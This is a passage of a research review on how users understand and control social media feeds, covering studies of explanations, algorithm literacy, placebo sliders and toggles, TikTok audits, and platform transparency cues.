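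FeedVis then put each person's feed next to everything their friends had posted over a period of up to a week. It also sorted friends by how many of their posts the feed had shown. Eleven of the people who had not known about the filter found they had misjudged friends. Seven of them had assumed that friends who never appeared in the feed did not post. One participant had taken a friend's absence as a sign that the two of them weren't close.

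Participants could also rearrange the results to match their preferences. On average, they moved 43% of their friends to a different category, but only 17% of the stories. Many were angry at first, but 21 of the 40 came to appreciate the filter during the session, often because the hidden posts were things like birthday wishes between other people.

Two to six months later, the researchers emailed everyone and 30 replied. Of these, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. Twenty-one had tried to shape what they saw. Thirteen had started using the feed's settings for the first time, mostly to sort posts by "Most Recent". Ten had changed how they dealt with friends, for example by liking more posts, liking fewer, or visiting a friend's page to make that friend turn up in the feed again. One had left Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

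Eslami and colleagues concluded that awareness had led to more active use and stronger feelings of control. Their evidence is better for use than for control, because they asked people only whether their satisfaction and use had changed. The evidence about control came from comments that people volunteered, and one person felt "less empowered" because Facebook could change the rules at any time.

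The evidence about use has problems too. The email gave liking more posts and switching to "Most Recent" as examples of changes, which may have prompted people to report them. The researchers reported that 83% had changed something, but they also counted nine people who reported no change, which would make it 70%. The study had no control group, and the ten people who didn't reply may have changed less than the others.

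Some of the reported changes probably gave people actual control. Sorting by "Most Recent" replaces the ranking with a rule anyone can predict. Someone who liked a friend's posts in order to keep seeing them was relying on a plausible theory about the ranking, but had no way to confirm it. The researchers could have run FeedVis again to see whether those friends' posts had become more visible, but they followed up only by email.

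### What explanations teach

Everyone in the FeedVis study saw the same kind of evidence, so the study can't show which information helped. *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) compared different explanations of Facebook's News Feed in an online experiment. *Path To Gain Functional Transparency In Artificial Intelligence With Meaningful Explainability* (2023) lists four types: What, How, Why and Objective.

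All the explanations made people more aware of how the system worked and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations were less useful for judging whether the system behaved sensibly and consistently or whether its output was correct.

One would expect this pattern because the participants got a general explanation, as *Combating Fake News with Interpretable News Feed Algorithms* (2018) points out. Ines could learn from a general explanation that her viewing history affects her feed, but she would need to see what the system had concluded about her to judge whether it was right. FeedVis users could spot mistakes because they were looking at their own friends. One man found his brother in the "sometimes shown" group and said he belonged in "mostly shown".

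People can become better at judging how much control they have over a feed without gaining more of it. A user might learn from an accurate explanation that hardly anything they do will affect what they see. That user would understand the feed better and, correctly, feel less in control. Rader and colleagues measured beliefs and judgments about the News Feed, so their results don't show what people did with their feeds afterwards.

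*I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) reports tests of a system that estimates mood from a person's writing. Explaining the system helped people who had no theory of how it worked, but could lower the confidence of people who already had one. Feeds differ from mood detectors, but many feed users also have their own theories of how the feed works, and an explanation that contradicts those theories might leave them more confused at first.

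### Why the same explanation helps some people more

In *The Effects of Explainability and User Control on Algorithmic Transparency* (2025), Moon, Kim and colleagues tested explanations and controls together, and asked whether their effects depended on algorithm literacy. They had 240 people use an invented short-video platform, with or without explanations of its recommendations and with or without features for controlling them. They also divided people into high and low literacy groups.

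Explanations and controls each made the platform seem more transparent and legitimate, and made people more satisfied with it. Literacy made a significant difference only when the platform had at least one of these features. Moon and colleagues see this as a new kind of digital divide, in which some people get more out of transparency than others. Dividing participants by explanations, controls and literacy left about 30 people in each of eight groups, which is not many for detecting how the three factors interact.

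A control can make a platform seem more transparent even though it doesn't explain how the platform works. The woman who tried News For You thought she knew why the app suggested articles, because she could configure it. Moon and colleagues measured how transparent the platform seemed to people, who could have rated it highly without being able to say correctly why a video appeared.

Literacy also mattered in *Understanding the "Why"* (2026), an experiment in which Alam, Rehman and colleagues gave 120 people descriptions of how Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X explain their recommendations. Participants rated how understandable, clear and satisfying the explanations were, whether they could act on them, and how far they trusted or doubted them. People with higher literacy gave better ratings, and ratings varied more with literacy than with the platform or the style of explanation. Most ratings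 were good, but many people doubted that platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work.

The two views are reasonably compatible, though Alam and colleagues call the combination a paradox. A reader can easily understand the explanation "You are seeing this because you watched similar videos" and believe it, while suspecting that the platform has left out the reason it ranks videos by viewing time. Someone who knows more about algorithms may be better able to notice the omission.

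Both teams conclude that literacy affects how much people get from transparency. This is plausible. Someone who knows that a feed compares users with each other can read "popular with people like you" as a description of a process, and might then ask what the platform means by "like you". The same phrase may sound like flattery to someone who doesn't know this. But neither experiment tested whether teaching people about algorithms changed their reactions. People who know about algorithms may differ in other ways, for example by being more interested in technology and more patient with explanations of it. If so, teaching everybody else the same facts wouldn't necessarily produce the same reactions.

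### Young adults who knew more and did less

The studies so far suggest that knowledge makes people more active, or at least more appreciative. But in a survey of 348 Americans aged 18 to 25, those with higher awareness and knowledge of algorithms were less likely to say they would act against misinformation by commenting on a post, sharing a correction or reporting it (Chung, 2025, *When knowing more means doing less*, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*). They also thought social media content was less reliable and less diverse.

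Chung suggests that the cause may be "algorithmic cynicism". The idea comes from research on privacy, where people who worry about their data often do little to protect it because they think nothing they do will help. Similarly, someone who learns how much a platform decides may feel less in control and conclude that resisting it is a waste of effort. Chung acknowledges that the survey did not measure cynicism, so it did not test this explanation.

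The effect on corrective action was also fairly small. Awareness and the intention to take corrective action had a correlation of −0.23, so awareness accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's intentions. Based on the spread of the answers, someone one point higher on the five-point awareness scale would be about 0.36 points lower on the five-point intention scale. After Chung allowed for age, education, how often people used social media and several other factors, the difference was 0.17 points. How often people used social media mattered more than awareness. Heavier users were more willing to act and scored lower on awareness, so part of the original correlation came from differences in use.

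The survey also covered whether people would look for views that differ from their own. The link with awareness was weaker still, at −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Chung found an indirect link in a statistical model that includes all the variables together: people who know more think their feeds are narrower, and people who think their feeds are narrow are less inclined to look for other views. But the causation in the second step could easily run the other way. People who seek out opposing views will probably find more of them in their feeds and therefore say that their feeds are diverse.

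People also rated their own knowledge, using an extended version of the awareness scale by Zarouali and colleagues. The scale asks them to rate from 1 to 5 how aware they are of various statements about algorithms. All the statements are meant to be true, so nobody can get one wrong. The average was 3.99. Some of the statements are critical of platforms, such as that algorithms can carry human prejudice or promote what serves the company's business interests. People who already distrusted social media may have scored higher because they agreed with these statements, which could explain some of the −0.40 correlation between awareness and believing that social media content is reliable.

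People who know more might also have good reasons to do less. One of the four corrective actions in the survey was leaving a comment to warn others, but a warning under a false post, like the angry comment under post B, could help to spread it. Someone who knows this may decide not to comment. A cynic would also not comment, and the survey doesn't distinguish between them. Asking people why they would not comment might show the difference.

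Feeling a loss of control can prompt people to act. Leibniz-HBI's *Algorithmic competence of young people on TikTok* reports that some young users who felt that the algorithm or their own screen time was getting out of control began interacting with the app more deliberately, or deleted it. Many surveys would count deleting TikTok as disengagement, but it gives the user complete control over that feed.

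### Awareness and perceived control in China

Ren and Jiang (2026) found a more hopeful result in *The impact of social media usage on algorithmic literacy among Chinese adults*, an online survey of 951 people aged 18 to 45. People who were more aware of algorithms did more to counteract algorithmic filtering. They also viewed algorithms more positively and had fewer mixed feelings about them.

The survey measured locus of control, which is how far people believe their own actions determine what happens to them. People who felt more in control had more favourable and less ambivalent attitudes to algorithms, and their awareness was more closely tied to positive attitudes. Locus of control and the wish to have accurate information each explained people's attitudes better than awareness did. Ren and Jiang treated perceived control as something people already had, which influenced how they reacted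 to what they knew. They did not show that awareness made anyone feel more in control.

This suggests a way to reconcile their results with Chung's. The same fact about ranking might encourage people who expect their actions to matter and discourage people who don't. But Ren and Jiang's analysis improved only modestly when they let the effect of awareness vary with people's motivation and sense of control, and it explained negative and mixed feelings poorly. The idea is worth testing, though the Chinese survey gives it only limited support.

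The two surveys also covered different kinds of behaviour. Correcting misinformation is a public act that mainly affects other people, while counteracting a filter affects one's own feed. Someone who learned about ranking could then leave fewer comments and make more deliberate searches, which would count as less active in the American survey and more active in the Chinese one. For a third survey, *How Algorithmic Awareness Predicts Passive and Active Social Media Content Engagement Behavior*, Pierre and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2025) studied 990 American adults and found that more awareness went with more passive engagement. Active engagement depended on passive engagement and on how much people disclosed about themselves.

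### What a survey at one moment can't show

All three of these surveys questioned people only once, so they would record the same association whether knowledge had led to control or attempts at control had led to knowledge. FeedVis gives good reason to think that knowledge often comes second. All 15 participants who already knew about the filter had used at least one setting to adjust their feeds, and none of the six who had never used a setting knew about it. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group also knew, and they said that seeing how many people each post reached had made them suspicious. Years on Facebook and number of friends made no noticeable difference. The participants who knew seem to have learned about the system by trying to do things with it.

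Another factor, such as education, could also produce both knowledge and control. Educated people may know more about algorithms and be more confident with settings menus. Researchers can ask about education and adjust for it, but curiosity and free time are harder to adjust for.

The results can also depend on who takes part. The Chinese survey and FeedVis both linked frequent social media use to more awareness, while Chung found less awareness among frequent users and thought that people who had grown up with these feeds might take them for granted. If the relationship between use and awareness differs between groups, a link between awareness and behaviour found in one group may not hold in others.

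Even a perfect survey of this kind would miss the most important result, which is whether people's actions worked. People can report what they did and how they felt about it, but they usually can't tell what effect it had, as Ines found with her crash videos.

### What researchers have measured

The table shows which results each study recorded. A dash means that the researchers did not report it as a result.

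| Study | Awareness | Correct understanding | Perceived control | Behaviour | Change in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eslami and colleagues | Interview questions | Some, about hidden friends | Volunteered comments | Self-reported | – |
| Rader and colleagues | Yes | Judgments of the feed's output | Judgments of whether users have it | – | – |
| Moon and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – |
| Alam and colleagues | – | – | Ratings of whether people could act on explanations | – | – |
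| Chung | Self-rated | – | – | Intentions only | – |
| Ren and Jiang | Yes | – | As a cause, not a result | Self-reported | – |

The row for Moon and colleagues is empty because they measured how transparent and legitimate the platform seemed and how satisfied people were, none of which is on the list.

The whole field has similar gaps. Of the 169 works that Gagrčin and colleagues reviewed, 117 dealt with what people know or believe about algorithms, 79 with how people feel about them, and 40 with what people do. Only ten used survey experiments. The reviewers found that researchers often assume that literacy has benefits, such as more agency, but rarely test for them. One exception was an after-school programme in which students spent 11 sessions investigating and experimenting with the platforms they used. Their understanding and agency both grew during the course. The programme involved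 much more teaching than a pop-up can offer, and students got to test their ideas instead of only reading about them.

Researchers can more easily test whether people understand a system correctly if they built it themselves, because they know how it works. *Exploring the Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* describes a controlled study in which 30 people used a recommender of research papers. The study tested how explanations of single recommendations and explanations of the whole system affected people's understanding of the system's behaviour. Such a study can't show whether that understanding would last in a commercial feed that changes every week. *Measuring the benefit of increased transparency and control in news recommendation* reports that researchers seldom evaluate explanations and controls in live news systems, and calls for more realistic studies.

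### Experiments that recorded what people did

Two experiments observed behaviour directly. In the laboratory study *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), researchers gave participants different information about how a recommendation algorithm worked and whether they would later get personalised recommendations. Participants behaved significantly differently depending on what they were told, even when the wording had changed only slightly. Because the researchers decided who got which information, the information must have caused the differences.

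This experiment is the firmest evidence that people act on what they learn about a recommender, as earlier interviews had suggested. But participants were responding to what they believed about the algorithm, so a false description might have affected them as much as a true one. In a survey after the experiment, some said they try to help the algorithm on the platforms they use, and others said they try to hide things from it. Both groups would need a fairly accurate idea of how the system works to succeed.

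The other experiment took place on Facebook itself. For *Frictions in News Consumption* (2025), Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman recruited users through Facebook ads and, with their permission, recorded which news pages they followed over five weeks. They randomly assigned 2,186 people to groups. Some got an interface that let them follow or unfollow popular news outlets with one click. Others got the same interface plus personalised information about either the outlets' reliability or their political slant. One group got the reliability information without the interface.

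Information alone had no detectable effect on which pages people followed. The interface alone did change their choices. Of those who got it, 73% added or removed at least one page, and their selections became less politically one-sided. But the pages they followed became more reliable only when the interface came with information about reliability. The average reliability score then rose by about 2.5 points, from about 86.5 on the scale that Braghieri and colleagues used, and was still 2.2 points higher four weeks later.

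People's existing knowledge may explain why information helped with reliability but not with slant. The correlation between the perceived and actual slant of people's news pages was 0.61, but for reliability it was only 0.19. People already knew enough about slant to act on it once acting became easy, but they knew much less about reliability, so they needed the information as well as the button.

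Participants might have picked reliable outlets to impress the researchers. To check this, Braghieri and colleagues told another group that the research team had given up its access to the list of pages participants followed, then asked for access again at the end. Reliability rose in that group too.

The experiment also came close to measuring actual control, because people said at the start what mix of slant and reliability they would ideally like. All three versions of the interface brought the pages they followed closer to that ideal, though most of the gap remained. People who were shown information about reliability closed 11% of the gap in reliability.

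Following a page affects which posts a platform considers for the feed, but not how it ranks them, and Braghieri and colleagues did not record the ranked feed. The information was also about news outlets, not the algorithm. A user who learned that shares count for 10 points might behave differently from one who learned that a newspaper is unreliable, and might have no setting that would let them act on what they learned.

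Part of the gain came from the researchers' choice of outlets. Simulated random picks from the same list closed 6% of the reliability gap, compared with 11% when people chose for themselves with the information. On average, participants followed 17% of the 12 pages on the list and only 0.1% of the other news pages the researchers tracked, although they were free to look further.

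## Can a feeling of control be false?

A setting can make people feel in control of a feed even if it doesn't work as labeled. Researchers call such a setting a placebo control. They can study its effect by building one and not telling people that it doesn't work.

In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) ran two paired studies, one with interviews and one online, using an experimental Twitter feed. The feed showed ten posts at a time and had a slider labelled "Popularity", with no explanation of how it worked. One version of the slider filtered posts by popularity, while another selected them at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had a slider, whether or not the slider worked. The random one raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

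When the posts weren't what people expected, they often blamed themselves, whether the slider was real or random. They also found it easy to explain why a post that didn't fit the setting belonged there. For instance, someone who asked for popular posts and got one with two likes could decide that it was popular in its own small circle. People who tried NAIRS, the fictional news recommender, explained away its override in much the same way.

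Vaccaro and colleagues also studied how people managed their feeds in everyday life. The settings on existing platforms had little effect on satisfaction, and people often relied on their own tricks, such as scrolling quickly past what they didn't want. A sham slider had pleased people more than real settings seemed to, perhaps partly because it changed the posts at once, whereas a button like "see fewer posts like this" works slowly, if at all.

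### How strong is the effect?

Seven years later, a team that included Vaccaro tried to find out why the slider had pleased people. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. The participants came from a panel that a survey organisation recruits from randomly sampled addresses. They picked topics, such as sport or technology, and the researchers filled the feed with posts on those topics rather than using the participants' own feeds.

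The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five feeds. One was chronological and one was shuffled, and neither had a setting. A third had a working popularity slider with seven positions, each showing posts from a different band of popularity. A fourth had a placebo slider, which shuffled all the posts, cut them into seven equal parts and showed a different part at each position. The last had a button that only swapped the first two threads in the feed. Afterwards people rated statements such as "I felt in control" and "I was satisfied with the final feed I saw".

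With this design the researchers could separate four reasons why a useless slider might please people.

| Possible reason | Who should be more satisfied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People expect the slider to improve the feed | Those who use it, working or not | Slightly more satisfied |
| People have learned to find clicking rewarding | Those who press any button, including the swap button | No practical difference |
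| People like having the option | Those who have a slider and leave it alone | No increase |
| Shuffling brings up fresher posts | Those with a shuffled feed and no setting | No practical difference |

Using the placebo slider raised the estimated chance that someone would feel in control from 8% to 12%, and satisfaction rose by a similar amount. The working slider did no better. Hsu and colleagues thus confirmed the 2018 finding that a placebo control can produce as much feeling of control as a real one.

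The effect was much smaller than in 2018. The biggest difference in satisfaction between any two of the five groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about one point then. Only around 30% of the people who had a slider used it, which lowered the average effect, but the effect was small even among those who did.

Hsu and colleagues then copied more of the 2018 method. They recruited Twitter users, filled the feed with recent posts from each person's own timeline, had some people try several versions in turn, and added a slider labeled only "Popularity". Across 123 people, satisfaction was about the same with a working slider as with none. People who had a slider and ignored it did feel more in control, but they were no more satisfied. The researchers suspect that people meant different things by "I felt in control". Those who left the slider alone may have meant that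 they could have changed the feed, while those who used it may have meant that they had changed it.

One difference between the experiments could explain much of the gap. In the 2018 experiment, people saw only ten posts unless they moved the slider, which brought up new ones. In the 2025 experiment, people could keep scrolling until their minute ran out. The random slider in 2018 may have been useful as a way to get more posts, so some of the satisfaction that looked like a placebo effect may have come from a real benefit. Hsu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

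Their own study has weak points too. Using a feed for a minute in the middle of a half-hour survey is very different from using one for years. They avoided asking participants what they expected from the slider, because the question can raise expectations, so their evidence for the expectations explanation is indirect. Participants also chose whether to use the slider, and those who already thought popular posts were better may have been more likely both to use it and to enjoy the result.

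### Does choosing mislead people?

In 1975 Ellen Langer reported that people who had picked their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to sell or swap it than people who were given one. Textbooks have since repeated her conclusion that choice creates a false sense of control. If she is right, any setting on a feed would create some illusion of control just by offering a choice.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) expected to find the same thing but came to doubt it. They point out that Langer's tickets carried pictures of football players, letters or symbols, so people may simply have liked the ticket they picked. They may also have feared that they would regret giving away a winning ticket they had chosen. People could have either reason without thinking their ticket was more likely to win.

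In 17 experiments with 10,825 people, most of them online, some people chose between equivalent options and others received one at random. In one lottery, each person had a number from 1 to 6 and could bet any part of a 50-cent bonus on it. People bet 21 cents on average whether they had chosen their number or been given it. Choice still made no difference when the odds were hard to work out or unknown. In a laboratory test with real chocolates, the researchers told people that the flavours might differ, although all the chocolates were the same. Picking their own chocolate did not make people expect to enjoy it more or actually enjoy it more.

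People did bet more when choosing could improve their odds. In another lottery, when every number had a 35% chance of winning, people who chose their number and people who didn't both bet 18 cents. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, so that a chooser could pick the best number, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers bet 20.

An apparent illusion of control appeared only when the researchers asked people to estimate their chances as a percentage. Given three identical boxes, one of which held a prize, people who chose their box gave it a 35.6% chance of winning on average, and those who didn't choose gave theirs 32.1%. But 76% of the participants gave the correct answer of one in three, so the difference came from a minority.

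An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without choice changing anybody's mind. Suppose that 72 out of 90 people think the boxes are equally likely to win, and the other 18 each give a favourite box a 50% chance and the other two boxes 25% each. If everyone chooses, the 18 take their favourites, and the average estimate for a person's own box is 36.7%. If the researchers hand out boxes at random, about six of the 18 get their favourite, and the average is 33.3%. The beliefs are the same in both cases, but people who choose can act on them.

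Klusowski and colleagues checked for this by looking at the box each person thought most likely to win. If choosing created an illusion, choosers should have been more confident about that box than non-choosers were. They were not more confident in the first four experiments that allowed this comparison. The researchers then designed two more experiments to test the point directly, in which some people estimated the chances before they had a box. They concluded from the whole series that choice reflects beliefs some people already hold.

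Placebo controls can still work. The label on a slider marked "Popularity" gives people a reason to believe that its positions differ. The lottery results suggest that the feeling of control comes from a false belief like this one, and that the act of choosing adds little. This agrees with what Hsu and colleagues found about the swap button and the sliders that people ignored.

### An offer to filter out toxic posts

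Expectations can also make a feed seem worse. Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026), in *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, showed people posts from a fictional platform and offered half of them the option to filter out toxic political content. The filter did nothing, so everyone saw the same posts, as Alqabandi (2025) had reported in the dissertation *Partisan pressure and algorithmic promises*.

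People who were offered a filter for toxic posts were more satisfied with the platform. But those who accepted the offer rated the posts as more hostile than did similar people who had not been given the choice. Comparing similar people matters because those who want such a filter are probably more sensitive to hostility to begin with. The researchers suggest that the offer raised people's expectations, so they examined the posts more critically or gave harsh ratings in the hope of "training" the algorithm.

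The second possibility would make the result less worrying, because someone who rates a mild post as hostile to correct the system may not have been more upset by it. We can't tell from the ratings alone which possibility is true.

In a follow-up experiment, people who saw only positive posts gave higher hostility ratings than people who saw a mixture of positive and negative ones. Perhaps the mild posts looked harsher with nothing worse beside them. If so, even a toxicity filter that worked perfectly could seem to have failed, and people would have more control than they thought.

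The popularity slider and the toxicity filter both raised expectations, but the slider made its users slightly happier with the posts, while the filter made its users more critical of them. The wording may explain the difference. Almost any post is popular to some degree, so users have little reason to think the slider failed, whereas users who are told that toxic posts will be removed may look for them and see every unpleasant post as a failure of the filter.

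### Are TikTok's explanations true?

On a real platform, outsiders don't know which settings and explanations are genuine. To find out, they have to run audits, usually by creating accounts, controlling what those accounts do, and recording what the platform shows them.

In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) audited the reasons TikTok gives for recommending a video. One of their accounts had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave it the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended.

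Someone who never comments would see that this explanation was wrong. But suppose Ines, who wants fewer car-crash videos, has commented on one or two of them. The explanation would seem right to her, and she might stop commenting and wait for the videos to go away. If TikTok also gives this explanation to people who have never commented, she can learn very little from it about whether her comments had anything to do with the videos she sees. It would be worse for her than no explanation, because she would be trying to fix the wrong cause.

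Her belief would also be harder to correct than a mistaken folk theory of her own, since it came from the company that runs the feed. Storms and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in the woman who believed she understood a news app because it had sliders.

### Does "Not interested" work?

Earlier tests gave users little reason to trust feedback buttons. In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used data from volunteers to test the buttons on YouTube and reported that even the most effective one prevented fewer than half of unwanted recommendations. That test is four years old, and the newest audit is of TikTok.

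Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to make a second copy of a feed, which ordinary users don't have. They recorded the data that the TikTok app sent to the company while an automated account watched and skipped videos. They then altered the data so that it appeared to come from a new account and sent it again. This gave the new account the same viewing history without it having watched anything. To test the method, they made four copies of an account that had watched cooking videos. The copies received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than fresh accounts.

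In the main experiments, the researchers first used automated accounts to simulate an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest. Cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5% of the feed, and fitness reached 38%. In accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed and the other two topics 1.5% each.

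They then copied a cooking account and had the copies behave differently for the next 200 videos.

| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then marked them "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the figure for an account with no history. The button outweighed the account's having just watched the video, which is normally a strong sign of interest. A user would notice this change, because a run of 20 videos would go from about six cooking videos to one.

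Skipping also worked, though less well. When Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison five times for each topic, "Not interested" did better in ten of the 15 runs, and skipping was about as effective in the other five. The people in the 2018 study who scrolled quickly past unwanted posts were using a different platform, but the same tactic would have given them some actual control on TikTok.

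In the last phase, after rejecting a topic for 200 videos, some accounts started watching it again while others kept rejecting it. Among accounts that had been skipping, those that started watching again got significantly more videos on the topic than those that kept skipping in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, and it happened less often in accounts that had used "Not interested".

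The word suits some users better than others. A person who gives up cooking videos and later starts watching them again probably wants more of them, so a feed that responds is working as it should. A person trying to stop gambling might watch a few betting videos on a bad evening and find the feed full of them again. That person would have wanted "Not interested" to act as a rule, but on TikTok, as on X, it seems to be only a signal that newer signals can outweigh. TikTok's keyword filters may be more reliable, though this audit did not cover them.

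"Not interested" on TikTok therefore does much of what people would expect, for as long as they keep using it. But the automated accounts pressed it on every video about the topic, and real people don't. In Ofcom's test with children, only 5% clicked it at all. On TikTok, users also have to find it, either in the "Share" menu or by holding a finger on the video. Someone who pressed it twice and gave up may have been right that it did nothing for them.

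Automated accounts have other drawbacks. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier audits, which took about nine person-months of work. The researchers found that much had changed in the three years since the original studies. Data that TikTok held on their accounts also suggested that, in certain tests, its recommender had ignored some deliberate actions, such as likes and follows. If a platform discounts what automated accounts do, an audit could underestimate how well a button works for people. The large effect that Kaplan and colleagues measured suggests that TikTok did not ignore their presses of "Not interested", but their percentages may go out of date as the earlier audits' results did.

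### How to tell perceived control from actual control

Asking people whether they feel in control can't show whether they are. To check, a researcher needs to know what the user wanted, what they believed the control would do, and how the feed changed compared with what would have happened if they hadn't used it.

Felt control and actual control can both be measured in videos removed. Suppose Ines gets about 30 crash videos in every 200. Before she presses "Not interested", a researcher asks how many she expects in the next 200, and she says ten. The researcher also copies her account, as Kaplan and colleagues did, and doesn't press the button on the copy. The copy then gets 30 crash videos and Ines gets 25, so she removed five videos, not the 20 she expected to. If she had answered 25, her sense of control would have been weak but accurate, which is better for her than a strong, false one.

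Researchers who collect users' predictions are also measuring something users care about. *PILOT* (2025), which tested a set of controls for social media feeds, found that people cared less about having more controls than about being able to predict what a control would do and then notice the effect in their feed.

Users' preferences also need to be recorded before they see a setting, because its design can influence what they choose. In the randomised trial *How does the design of social media content controls shape users choice*, the default option steered people's choice about sensitive content. When invited to review their choice after browsing, people whom the default had steered away from "Reduced sensitive content" were no more likely to switch than anyone else. A platform could cite the setting as evidence that these people got what they chose, even though its design had influenced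 their choice.

Studies of how a control makes people feel need a placebo comparison, but they typically compare a new control with no control or with existing platforms. Wu and colleagues compared a mock-up with the services people already used, and the average rating of control rose from 2.77 for those services to 4.51 for the mock-up. Some of that increase could come from people expecting a researcher's new design to be better. Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2024) contrast this kind of study with a placebo-controlled one, in which the comparison group gets something that looks the same but doesn't work. If satisfaction averaged 4.0 with no control, 4.4 with a sham and 4.5 with the real control, a conventional study would show a gain of half a point, although only a tenth of a point came from what the control did.

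That result would still leave open whether the control worked, because the control might have changed the feed a great deal in ways that people didn't notice or care about. Only a record of the feed could show whether it did, and neither the experiments with popularity sliders nor the ratings by Wu and colleagues show how a commercial feed responds.

### Does a placebo do harm if people like it?

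Some placebo buttons are probably harmless. Hsu and colleagues mention crosswalk buttons and door-close buttons in lifts that do nothing except give people a sense of control. A pedestrian who presses a crosswalk button that does nothing waits no longer than they would have otherwise.

There may even be cases where a user would want a platform to deceive them. Hsu and colleagues give the examples of a platform that quietly ignores requests for more dieting videos from a person with an eating disorder, and one that tells a person who has been reading bad news for hours that there is nothing new. In a 2013 survey that offers some support for this, 76% of people thought a placebo treatment was acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help. But a doctor has examined the patient and owes them a duty of care, whereas a platform would be guessing at a diagnosis from viewing habits and earns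 money from the person's attention.

The argument for sham controls in ordinary feeds is weak, mostly because the benefit is so small. If the newer experiment is right, a sham slider raises satisfaction by about a tenth of a point, and only in the short term. Meanwhile, people who use the slider to find out what is popular get false information. The 2018 participants who blamed themselves for a random feed also show that a sham control can protect a platform from complaints it deserves, because users who think they set the slider badly have no reason to ask the company to fix it.

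A false sense of control can also lead people to take risks. Hsu and colleagues cite an experiment by Laura Brandimarte and colleagues in which people shared more information when they had finer control over how they shared it. Sharing more is reasonable if the controls work. But Facebook once let users restrict their data to "Friends Only" while still passing it to other companies' apps that those friends used, which led to a $5 billion settlement. Those users might have kept more of their privacy by posting less.

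People who find out that one setting was fake may stop trusting the others. Hsu and colleagues suggest that low trust could make genuine settings seem less effective than they are, which they call a possible "nocebo effect", the opposite of a placebo effect.

The harm from a placebo control depends mainly on what the person would have done without it. Someone who wanted slightly more popular posts loses almost nothing. Someone trying to stop gambling who believes a filter is keeping betting videos away may put off deleting the app.

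## What do platforms explain and let users change today?

Most of what users can learn about a feed without leaving the app comes from transparency cues, such as the word "Suggested" above a post, a "Why you're seeing this" line in a menu, or a page of topic settings. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Behind the Feed*, collected 210 of them from the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn. They took a screenshot of each cue and recorded every step needed to reach it. To count, a cue had to concern a recommendation, an advert or a moderation decision. It also had to give a reason or source, lead to more information, or let the user take some action.

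### Four things a cue can do for a user

Suppose one of Ines's car-crash videos carries the note "Suggested because you watched similar videos". The note gives her legibility, since she can tell that the platform chose the video and roughly why. A "See less" button would add control. If the note also linked to her watch history with the similar videos marked, she could check the claim, which Guo and Wei call verifiability. If she could tell the platform its reason was wrong and have the decision reviewed, she would have contestability.

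Guo and Wei judge design choices by their effect on legibility, control, verifiability and contestability. In their view, hiding a cue in a menu reduces both legibility and control, while placing a control next to the post improves both. Giving a personalised reason without supporting evidence reduces verifiability, and an appeal route improves only contestability. None of the design choices they list improves all four, and they did not test any of these judgments on users.

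| What the cue was about | Cues | Visible beside the item | Linked to evidence | Open to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations and ranking | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertising | 67 | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Moderation and integrity | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |
| All | 210 | 18% | 14% | 5% |

Of the 114 cues about recommendations, 86% supported legibility, but they did badly on everything else. Only ten were visible beside the post, eight led to something a user could check, and two gave the user a way to challenge the decision. Cues about adverts did better on evidence, partly because platforms already keep public libraries of the adverts they run.

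Of the 210 cues, 55% offered no direct action, 29% let users act on a single item, for example by hiding it, and 11% let them change a preference. Only 9% of all cues stated how much an action would affect or how long it would last. Even among the cues that offered an action, 86% left this out, so the woman who could not tell what the thumbs in News For You would do had a common problem.

Guo and Wei also counted the steps needed to reach each cue. Labels on the post took none, menus a median of two, settings pages four, and policy documents five. They call the result "compliance by displacement", meaning a platform can truthfully say it provides an explanation while keeping it where few people will go.

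The percentages count every cue equally, whether it is a label that appears fifty times a day or a help page that nobody opens. A company that published ten more help pages would therefore lower its share of visible cues without hiding anything. Guo and Wei report no measure of agreement between coders, and they warn that apps differ by region, device and account. They also did not check whether the explanations were true, and the audit of TikTok's stated reasons suggests that some are not.

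### Lists of topics

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) and later renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested". Social Media Today, a trade publication, quoted Meta's explanation that "Show More" would "temporarily" raise the ranking score of a reel and others like it, but the quotation doesn't say for how long. With *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), Meta let users click on a reel to see how their earlier activity "may have informed" the models that chose it. Luria's participants had complained about this use of "may" in privacy policies.

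Instagram's "Your Algorithm" goes further by showing users some of what the system has inferred about them. *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company began testing it on Reels in October 2025, then added it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. The general launch on Reels came in December 2025.

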